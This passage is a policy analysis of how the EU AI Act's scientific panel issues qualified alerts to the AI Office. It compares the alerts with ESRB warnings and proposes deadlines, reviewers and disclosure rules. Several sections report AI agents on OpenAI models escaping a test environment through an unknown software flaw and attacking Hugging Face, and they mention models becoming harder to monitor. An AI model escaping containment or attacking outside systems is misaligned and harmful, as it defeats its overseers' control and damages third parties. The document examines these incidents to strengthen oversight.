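No provision expressly requires or forbids publishing a qualified alert. The closest is Article 12 of the implementing regulation, which requires the panel to work transparently. The secretariat must publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, unless this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the EU.

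Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out. Someone who wants alerts published can therefore argue that an alert is a reasoned opinion and that the secretariat must release at least a version without secrets.

The argument against publication is also reasonable. The implementing regulation uses "qualified alert" as a separate term throughout, and Article 12 doesn't list it among the things to publish. The secure interface suggests that the Commission expected alerts to contain sensitive material. Even if alerts count as opinions, "strategic interests" is broad enough to justify withholding many of them.

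The ESRB's General Board can vote to publish a warning, but the implementing regulation does not give the panel a vote on publishing its alerts. Panel members also sign a declaration that they won't reveal confidential information from their work.

A hearing could make a concern public earlier. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence for an alert. The list of participants and the conclusions must be public. A newspaper could then report that the panel was studying a particular danger, even without seeing the alert.

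### The AI Office's influence over the panel

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which also require its agreement. It also manages conflicts of interest and decides what to make public under Article 12.

The Commission appoints the experts for two-year terms, which it can renew, and chooses the chair and vice-chair after the panel recommends candidates. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence. An expert who wants another term may therefore hesitate to send an alert that criticises the AI Office's earlier inaction.

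The ESRB has a milder version of this problem. The ECB provides its secretariat and, as a bank supervisor, can also receive ESRB alerts. But the ECB is only one of many possible addressees, whereas every qualified alert goes to the AI Office.

These ties also have advantages. AI Office staff who work with the panel every week can tell members what evidence would be useful and what the Commission already knows, so a weak alert may never reach a vote. Members also have other jobs, and few could run a secure document system themselves.

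### The case for this design

One argument for the design is speed. New AI models appear every few weeks, so the ESRB's process, in which addressees often have a year or more to report, would be far too slow. The AI Office has to make its first decision within two weeks and already has the powers it needs. But speed does not explain why the Office can close an alert without giving reasons. It has the same two weeks to refuse a request for information, and it must give reasons when it does.

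Trade secrets are a stronger argument for secrecy. An alert might describe how a model was trained, which could help competitors, or how to get around its safeguards, which could help attackers. This justifies keeping parts of an alert from the public, and perhaps from most of the panel. But the AI Office could still tell the panel its main reason without revealing these details, so the argument doesn't justify giving the panel no explanation.

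Providers' rights also matter, since an alert concerns one company's product. If the panel published an unfounded alert about a small provider, customers might leave before the AI Office found the mistake. In the preamble to the implementing regulation, the Commission says it requires a majority of the panel because of the possible consequences for a provider. Article 94 of the Act also gives providers procedural rights when the Commission uses its powers.

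Finally, the Commission answers to the European Parliament, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, but no one can vote the experts out if they damage a useful product. This is a good reason for Article 90 to say that the Commission "may" act on an alert. It is a weaker reason to let the Commission decline to act without explaining why, because a duty to explain would leave the decision with the Commission and give Parliament more to judge it by.

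### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most members are academics, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

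Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, worried in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would keep out the best specialists, and wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include the quotas. At least four-fifths of the panel's members, or 48 of 60, must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The published list has 49 members from those countries. The other 11, one short of the maximum, include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

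The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other, about safety, security and outside testing, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

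Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. In one case, more than 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel about such incidents.

The incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model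 escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The dispute also affects alerts, because Article 90 uses the same term. If the lawyers are right, the panel may have no power to send an alert about an unreleased model, however dangerous. On the Commission's reading, the panel could send an alert after the model had escaped, but that would be too late to prevent the first attack.

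On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information are the usual first step and that formal investigations could follow.

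The panel helped to write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether each escape affected the EU and explain what they had changed. At the meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work.

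So far, the panel's visible influence has come through ordinary advice to the AI Office when the Office was already acting. Such advice may often work better than a formal alert, because the experts can shape the questions without first getting 31 votes. But this experience doesn't show what would happen if the panel wanted action and the Office did not, which is when an alert would matter most.

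Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert. The page doesn't mention any rules of procedure either, although the secretariat must publish them without undue delay. The panel may not have issued an alert yet, or the AI Office may have received and closed one, which it can do without any announcement.

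## Designing an alert about an AI model: addressees, deadlines and consequences

An obvious fix for the AI Act's procedure is to copy the ESRB's duty to act or explain, so that the AI Office could no longer close an alert without giving the scientific panel a reason. But the ESRB writes to states about risks that build up slowly across a whole sector, while an AI alert may concern one company's model released last month. Some of the ESRB's methods therefore suit AI alerts better than others.

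### Where the comparison is weak

Seven years passed between the ESRB's adoption of its first housing warnings, in September 2016, and its publication of a third round of grades for six of the eight countries, in September 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that a model led its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If every lead had lasted that long, 52 models would have held first place in those seven years. The 88 days between the adoption and publication of the 2019 warnings would have covered almost two such leads.

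Delay did limited harm in housing because a late mortgage limit still covers every loan that banks make afterwards. A late order about an AI model may protect almost nobody, because most users have by then moved to its successor. If the provider has published the model's weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run a copy, an order to the provider can't restrict those copies either.

The successor may share the fault, though, because developers reuse their training methods. It would make sense for an alert to describe the fault and cover later models from the same provider until the provider shows that they do not have it. Article 90 contains no such rule, so the panel may have to send a new alert for each model.

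A company also reacts differently from a state. It can repair or switch off a model the same day, whereas Luxembourg needed two years to pass its mortgage law. It can also sue or withdraw the product from the EU, and its owners lose money if the experts are wrong. Its reply is also harder to grade, because an alert about one model produces only one reply, whereas the assessors could compare the 31 authorities that answered the ESRB's request for property data.

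The comparison holds best for the AI Office. Like most of the ESRB's addressees, it is a public authority that has its own powers and may have reasons to delay using them. Act-or-explain recommendations suit that situation.

The comparison also holds better when many companies have the same problem. Punto Informatico reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. A weakness that common looks more like a housing boom than a single defective product. Since Article 90 concerns single models, the panel would have to send several similar alerts or give the AI Office general advice.

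### Who should receive the alert

| Addressee | Power to act | Incentive | Risk of leaks | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Can demand documents, test the model and restrict it | Wants safe models, but acting may expose its own earlier inaction | Low | It closes alerts about dangers that later incidents confirm |
| Provider | Can repair or switch off the model at once | Wants to avoid accidents, but also to keep selling | Already knows its own secrets, but may identify an informant | It reports a repair and the fault returns |
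| National authorities | Can act on many products built on the model, but not on the model | Closer to the victims, less responsible for the model | High if all 27 countries receive it | Each waits for the AI Office |
| All of them | The widest | Each can leave the work to the others | Highest | Their replies refer to one another |

The AI Office has the strongest powers but few people to use them. Its unit for the most advanced models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which cites Politico. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

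The Office has also depended on companies agreeing to give it access. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August the Office has been able to demand access. But it still needs staff who can test a model and a safe place to do it, because a model that is good at cyberattacks could do harm if malicious people gained access to it.

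A provider can act fastest, and it may learn something new from an alert. ECO reported Virkkunen as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. But a provider that receives the full evidence may work out which employee supplied it. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and forwarding their reports to the employer would defeat the channel's purpose. The panel would have to send the provider a version of the evidence without details that could identify the employee.

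An alert addressed only to "OpenAI" might also sit in a legal department. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that providers can sign to show how they meet the Act, offers a way around this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must say who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The panel could write to the person who owns the risk and copy in the one who oversees it. The Code doesn't provide for alerts to be sent this way, and the approach would not work with Meta, which refused to sign.

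National authorities mostly deal with AI systems that companies build on another company's model. The AI Office oversees the models and any systems made by a model's own provider, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sets out. A national authority can't order OpenAI to change a model, but it can warn hospitals or banks in its country.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking an alert, independently of the others, the risk is 1% when only the AI Office receives it and about 25% when 27 national authorities also receive it.

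These differences are a reason to require a reply only from the AI Office, send the facts to the provider, and send national authorities only the practical advice. If the provider must also act, it needs a separate request with its own deadline. The ESRB used separate requests in the Netherlands, where it could see that the central bank had acted and the finance ministry had not.

### What to ask for, and by when

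Experts can report a finding and leave the response open. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, did this in its brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel published the brief on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack, and said that stopping this incident was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The diagnosis was serious, but the panel set no deadline for OpenAI or any government to answer it.

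Experts can agree more quickly on an alert that only states a finding. A biologist may be sure that a model gives dangerous advice without knowing whether the remedy is a filter, a restricted release or a new training run. But nobody can check the response to such an alert, because the experts haven't asked for anything. A sign of failure would be a growing number of alerts that nobody can classify as followed or ignored.

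If an alert requests an action, the reply can be checked against that request, but the experts will have more to argue about. They might spend weeks on the wording, or ask for something so mild that the AI Office was going to do it anyway. Choosing from a short list of possible requests would reduce both problems. The panel could leave the engineering to others and ask the AI Office to obtain particular documents, test the model, require a repair or consider designation.

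An alert should make a request specific enough that the panel can check whether it was met. An addressee told to "improve the containment of AI agents" can reply with a letter about ongoing efforts. If the request is instead "By 26 August, obtain a list of all cases this year in which a model left a closed test environment, with proof that each route is shut", the panel can check whether the addressee has the list. The panel should also write down what would count as a full answer before it reads any replies, because the ESRB's practice of finishing its standards after reading them leaves room to lower the standards.

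The AI Office now has two weeks to give its first answer to an alert, which is a sensible deadline. A request for more information should only pause that deadline, and the Office should be able to pause it only once, so that an alert cannot be delayed for months. The panel also needs a quick way to issue an alert, since 31 members have to vote for one. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed its work on cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks separately at its November meeting. A group of specialists in one of these fields could issue a provisional alert that lapses unless the whole panel confirms it within a week. That would require changing the implementing regulation.

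### What happens if the AI Office does nothing

| Consequence of inaction | Main advantage | Main drawback | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasoned reply to the panel | Cheap, and leaves the decision with the Commission | Invites stock phrases | The same sentences appear in replies to different alerts |
| A grade from outside reviewers | Exposes weak reasons | Reviewers need access to secrets | Nearly every reply gets the top grade |
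| Publication of poor replies | Gives Parliament and the press something to use | Has no effect if nobody presses the point | Replies get longer and decisions stay the same |
| An automatic information request | Silence no longer ends the matter | Burdens the provider when the alert is wrong | Documents pile up without a conclusion |
| An automatic evaluation | Produces new evidence | Needs scarce staff and computing power | Tests finish after the model has been replaced |
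| Presumed designation | Puts lasting duties on the provider | Punishes the provider for the Office's delay | Courts annul it, or the panel stops sending alerts |

The main choice is which step an alert should trigger automatically, and it depends partly on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that catching a real danger early saves 100 million euros, and that an information request costs 1 million in staff time and uncovers a real danger half the time. The request is then worth sending if the alert has more than a 2% chance of being right. If taking the model off the market for a month costs 60 million and always prevents the damage, it is worth doing only if that chance is above 60%.

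The figures are invented, but large changes to them would not close the gap between the two thresholds. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. An automatic step should therefore do little harm and be easy to reverse, so it could be an information request but not a market ban.

Legislators seem to have expected alerts to lead to action, since according to the Act's preamble they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission, *Recital 163*). Under the binding text of Article 90, however, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to (ai-act-law.eu). A rule that the AI Office must send an information request after an alert, unless it gives reasons not to, would be close to the preamble and still let the Office refuse.

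The panel could also attach a draft request for information to the alert, so that the Office would only have to correct and send it. According to Mondaq, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, and the panel could draft most of this.

An automatic request for documents needs a second deadline, by which the AI Office states its conclusions, because collecting documents does not guarantee a decision. In early November, ten weeks after the first formal requests, Virkkunen said the companies had replied and the Office was still analysing their answers, according to ECO.

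When the AI Office refuses to act on an alert, someone outside the Office should judge its reasons. The scientific panel knows the evidence best but has an interest in having been right. The European Commission's implementing regulation creates a reserve list of experts who met the panel's criteria but did not get a seat, and reviewers could come from this list. These experts have the relevant knowledge and did not vote on the alert. But they may hope for a seat, and the Commission fills the seats, so the AI Board or the European Parliament should choose the reviewers.

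Unlike the ESRB, the reviewers should label an accepted explanation for inaction differently from an action. They should also give each accepted explanation an expiry date, because a reason such as "the provider is cooperating" may be good in August but no longer good in November.

Presumed designation is the strongest option, with a precedent in the Act's computing threshold. But a provider can calculate its computing power in advance, and it can't predict an alert. A small company could take on costly duties because the 37 officials were too busy to respond to an alert. The panel would probably send fewer alerts as a result, leaving the public worse informed than under a milder rule.

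The Commission could promise reasoned replies without any change in the law. Automatic requests would probably need new rules, and presumed designation would need an amendment to the Act itself.

### When the public should hear of it

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the OpenAI agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Organisations running the same software needed a prompt warning, but they also needed time to fix the flaw before criminals learned the details.

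The panel could meet both needs with a short public notice and a confidential annex. The notice would give the date, the kind of danger, the precautions that others can take and the date by which the AI Office must answer. It would name the provider only if users need the name to protect themselves or the provider has already disclosed the problem. The annex would stay secret until the provider repaired the fault or 30 days passed, whichever came first, with an extension only for a stated reason. Without a time limit, a provider could keep the annex secret by not repairing the fault.

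Each choice can go wrong in a recognisable way. If the panel publishes too much, others copy the attack before the flaw is repaired. If it waits too long, victims learn of the danger from the press, as the Commission did in some cases. If it removes too much detail, security staff can't tell from the notice what to do differently.

### False alarms, experts' interests and overload

Some alerts will be wrong. The panel can already withdraw or correct one, and if it has published a notice, it should publish the correction just as prominently. It could also report each year how its past alerts turned out. If later evidence confirmed six of 20 alerts, contradicted ten and left four unclear, the 30% success rate would easily justify information requests under the figures above, but not market bans.

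Companies will also ask who the experts are. Members must not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence, and they must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. These rules are better at identifying financial ties than strong beliefs. A scientist who has argued for years that AI agents are dangerous may read weak evidence as proof, and one who hopes for a job at a leading company may dismiss strong evidence. The panel could publish who stayed out of each vote because of an interest, which the ESRB has never done for its governors.

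Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If both bodies raised the same alarm, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two panels with no members in common.

The Act gives providers procedural rights when the Commission uses its powers, but an alert can hurt a provider's reputation before then. Giving the provider a week to correct the facts before publication would deal with most mistakes, such as a test on the wrong version of a model. In an emergency, the panel could publish protective advice first and hear the provider afterwards, as long as the advice doesn't depend on who was to blame.

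Overload is harder to solve. If an alert occupies four officials for two weeks, five alerts after one alarming incident would take up 20 of the unit's 37 staff. The panel should have to rank its open alerts, so that the Office could start with the most serious and truthfully give "lower priority, next review on 1 October" as its reason for delaying the others. This would work better than a yearly quota, which would lead the panel to hold back alerts in spring and might leave it with none in December. If the Office began reusing the same reasons or often pausing the deadline, those would be early signs of fatigue. The panel has announced no alerts so far, however, so the more immediate worry is that it will not issue any.

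### The Hugging Face breach with dates

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, according to the company's technical report of August 2026, though Hardwareluxx dates the start to 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, at the end of the month, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, and that the Commission would see whether to follow up more formally.

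The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, 109 days after OpenAI had identified its agents.

The panel had existed since 1 June and could have sent an alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission had planned to rely on such alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only in the tenth month of that year, so for most of the year there were no experts to send one.

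Suppose a member had started drafting on 22 July and the panel had adopted a complete alert a week later. The middle column follows the current rules. The right-hand column is an inference from the ESRB's record and does not reproduce any law or published proposal.

| Date in 2026 | Under the AI Act | Under an act-or-explain version |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | The panel sends the alert to the AI Office | The panel sends the alert and a draft information request to the AI Office, and a summary of the facts to OpenAI |
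| 5 August | Nobody owes anything | OpenAI owes the panel and the AI Office any corrections and a list of its precautions |
| 12 August | The AI Office must decide whether to act, but if it closes the alert, it owes the panel no reasons | The AI Office owes the panel either notice that it has sent the request or written reasons for refusing; if it gives neither, the request goes out that day |
| 26 August | OpenAI owes documents only if the Office has requested them, by the date in the request | OpenAI owes the AI Office the documents; if the Office refused to ask for them, the reviewers owe the panel a grade for its reasons |
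| 9 September | Nobody owes the panel a conclusion | The AI Office owes the panel and the AI Board its conclusion, and the panel owes the public a summary without secrets |

The whole act-or-explain procedure takes six weeks, one week less than the median lead on Epoch AI's index. Under it, specific questions would have reached OpenAI by 12 August, 86 days earlier than they did. That is the best case, because the AI Office might have refused.

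On 12 August the Office could have given a respectable reason for not yet sending questions, which was that OpenAI had come forward voluntarily and promised more information. Reviewers should probably have accepted that for a few weeks. But the Commission later found the companies' voluntary information insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews. If the reason had been valid only until 9 September, the Office would then have had to send its questions or find a better reason. Questions sent that day would still have been 58 days earlier than 6 November.

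A faster panel could have done worse under the current rules. If it had sent a complete alert on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, the two weeks would have ended on 31 July, before the AI Office's powers began. The Office could have taken little formal action, so it would have had to close the alert or ask for more information to gain time. Under an act-or-explain rule, the Office could have replied that it would send the request on 2 August.

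Neither version could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was behind it. Either could have helped only by getting similar faults caught earlier, at OpenAI or elsewhere. An information request does this only if officials read the answers and act on them.

OpenAI could also have disputed whether an alert about an unreleased model was allowed. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to the company's report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that the Act may cover such models even if a company never releases them.

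The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. OpenAI had to report this breach under the Act, but companies may not have to report future ones, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A panel that waited for official reports could therefore miss the next case. A clearer rule would allow an alert about any model, released or not, whose actions reach people or computers outside the company that built it.

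### Published proposals

Most public proposals from this period focus more on stronger enforcement than on how the AI Office should answer its experts. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step that proves necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

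This resembles the binding directions that the UK's Financial Policy Committee keeps in reserve. It would make providers fear an alert more, but the AI Office could still decline to take the first step without telling the panel why. It would therefore work well alongside a duty to explain, which matters more when the step the Office declines to take is a serious one.

The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves, such as their computing power and test results. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, from the same month, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for incident reporting, learning from near misses and evaluations that do not depend on the developers. These measures would give the panel better evidence. They may become more urgent, because the Commission has, according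 to Uuk, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor.

The open letter's third request is that the EU back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which countries coordinate financial regulation. A board of states could address faults that many companies share, and the ESRB's methods suit that task better than they suit an alert about one model. The board would still have difficulty advising powerful countries such as the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.
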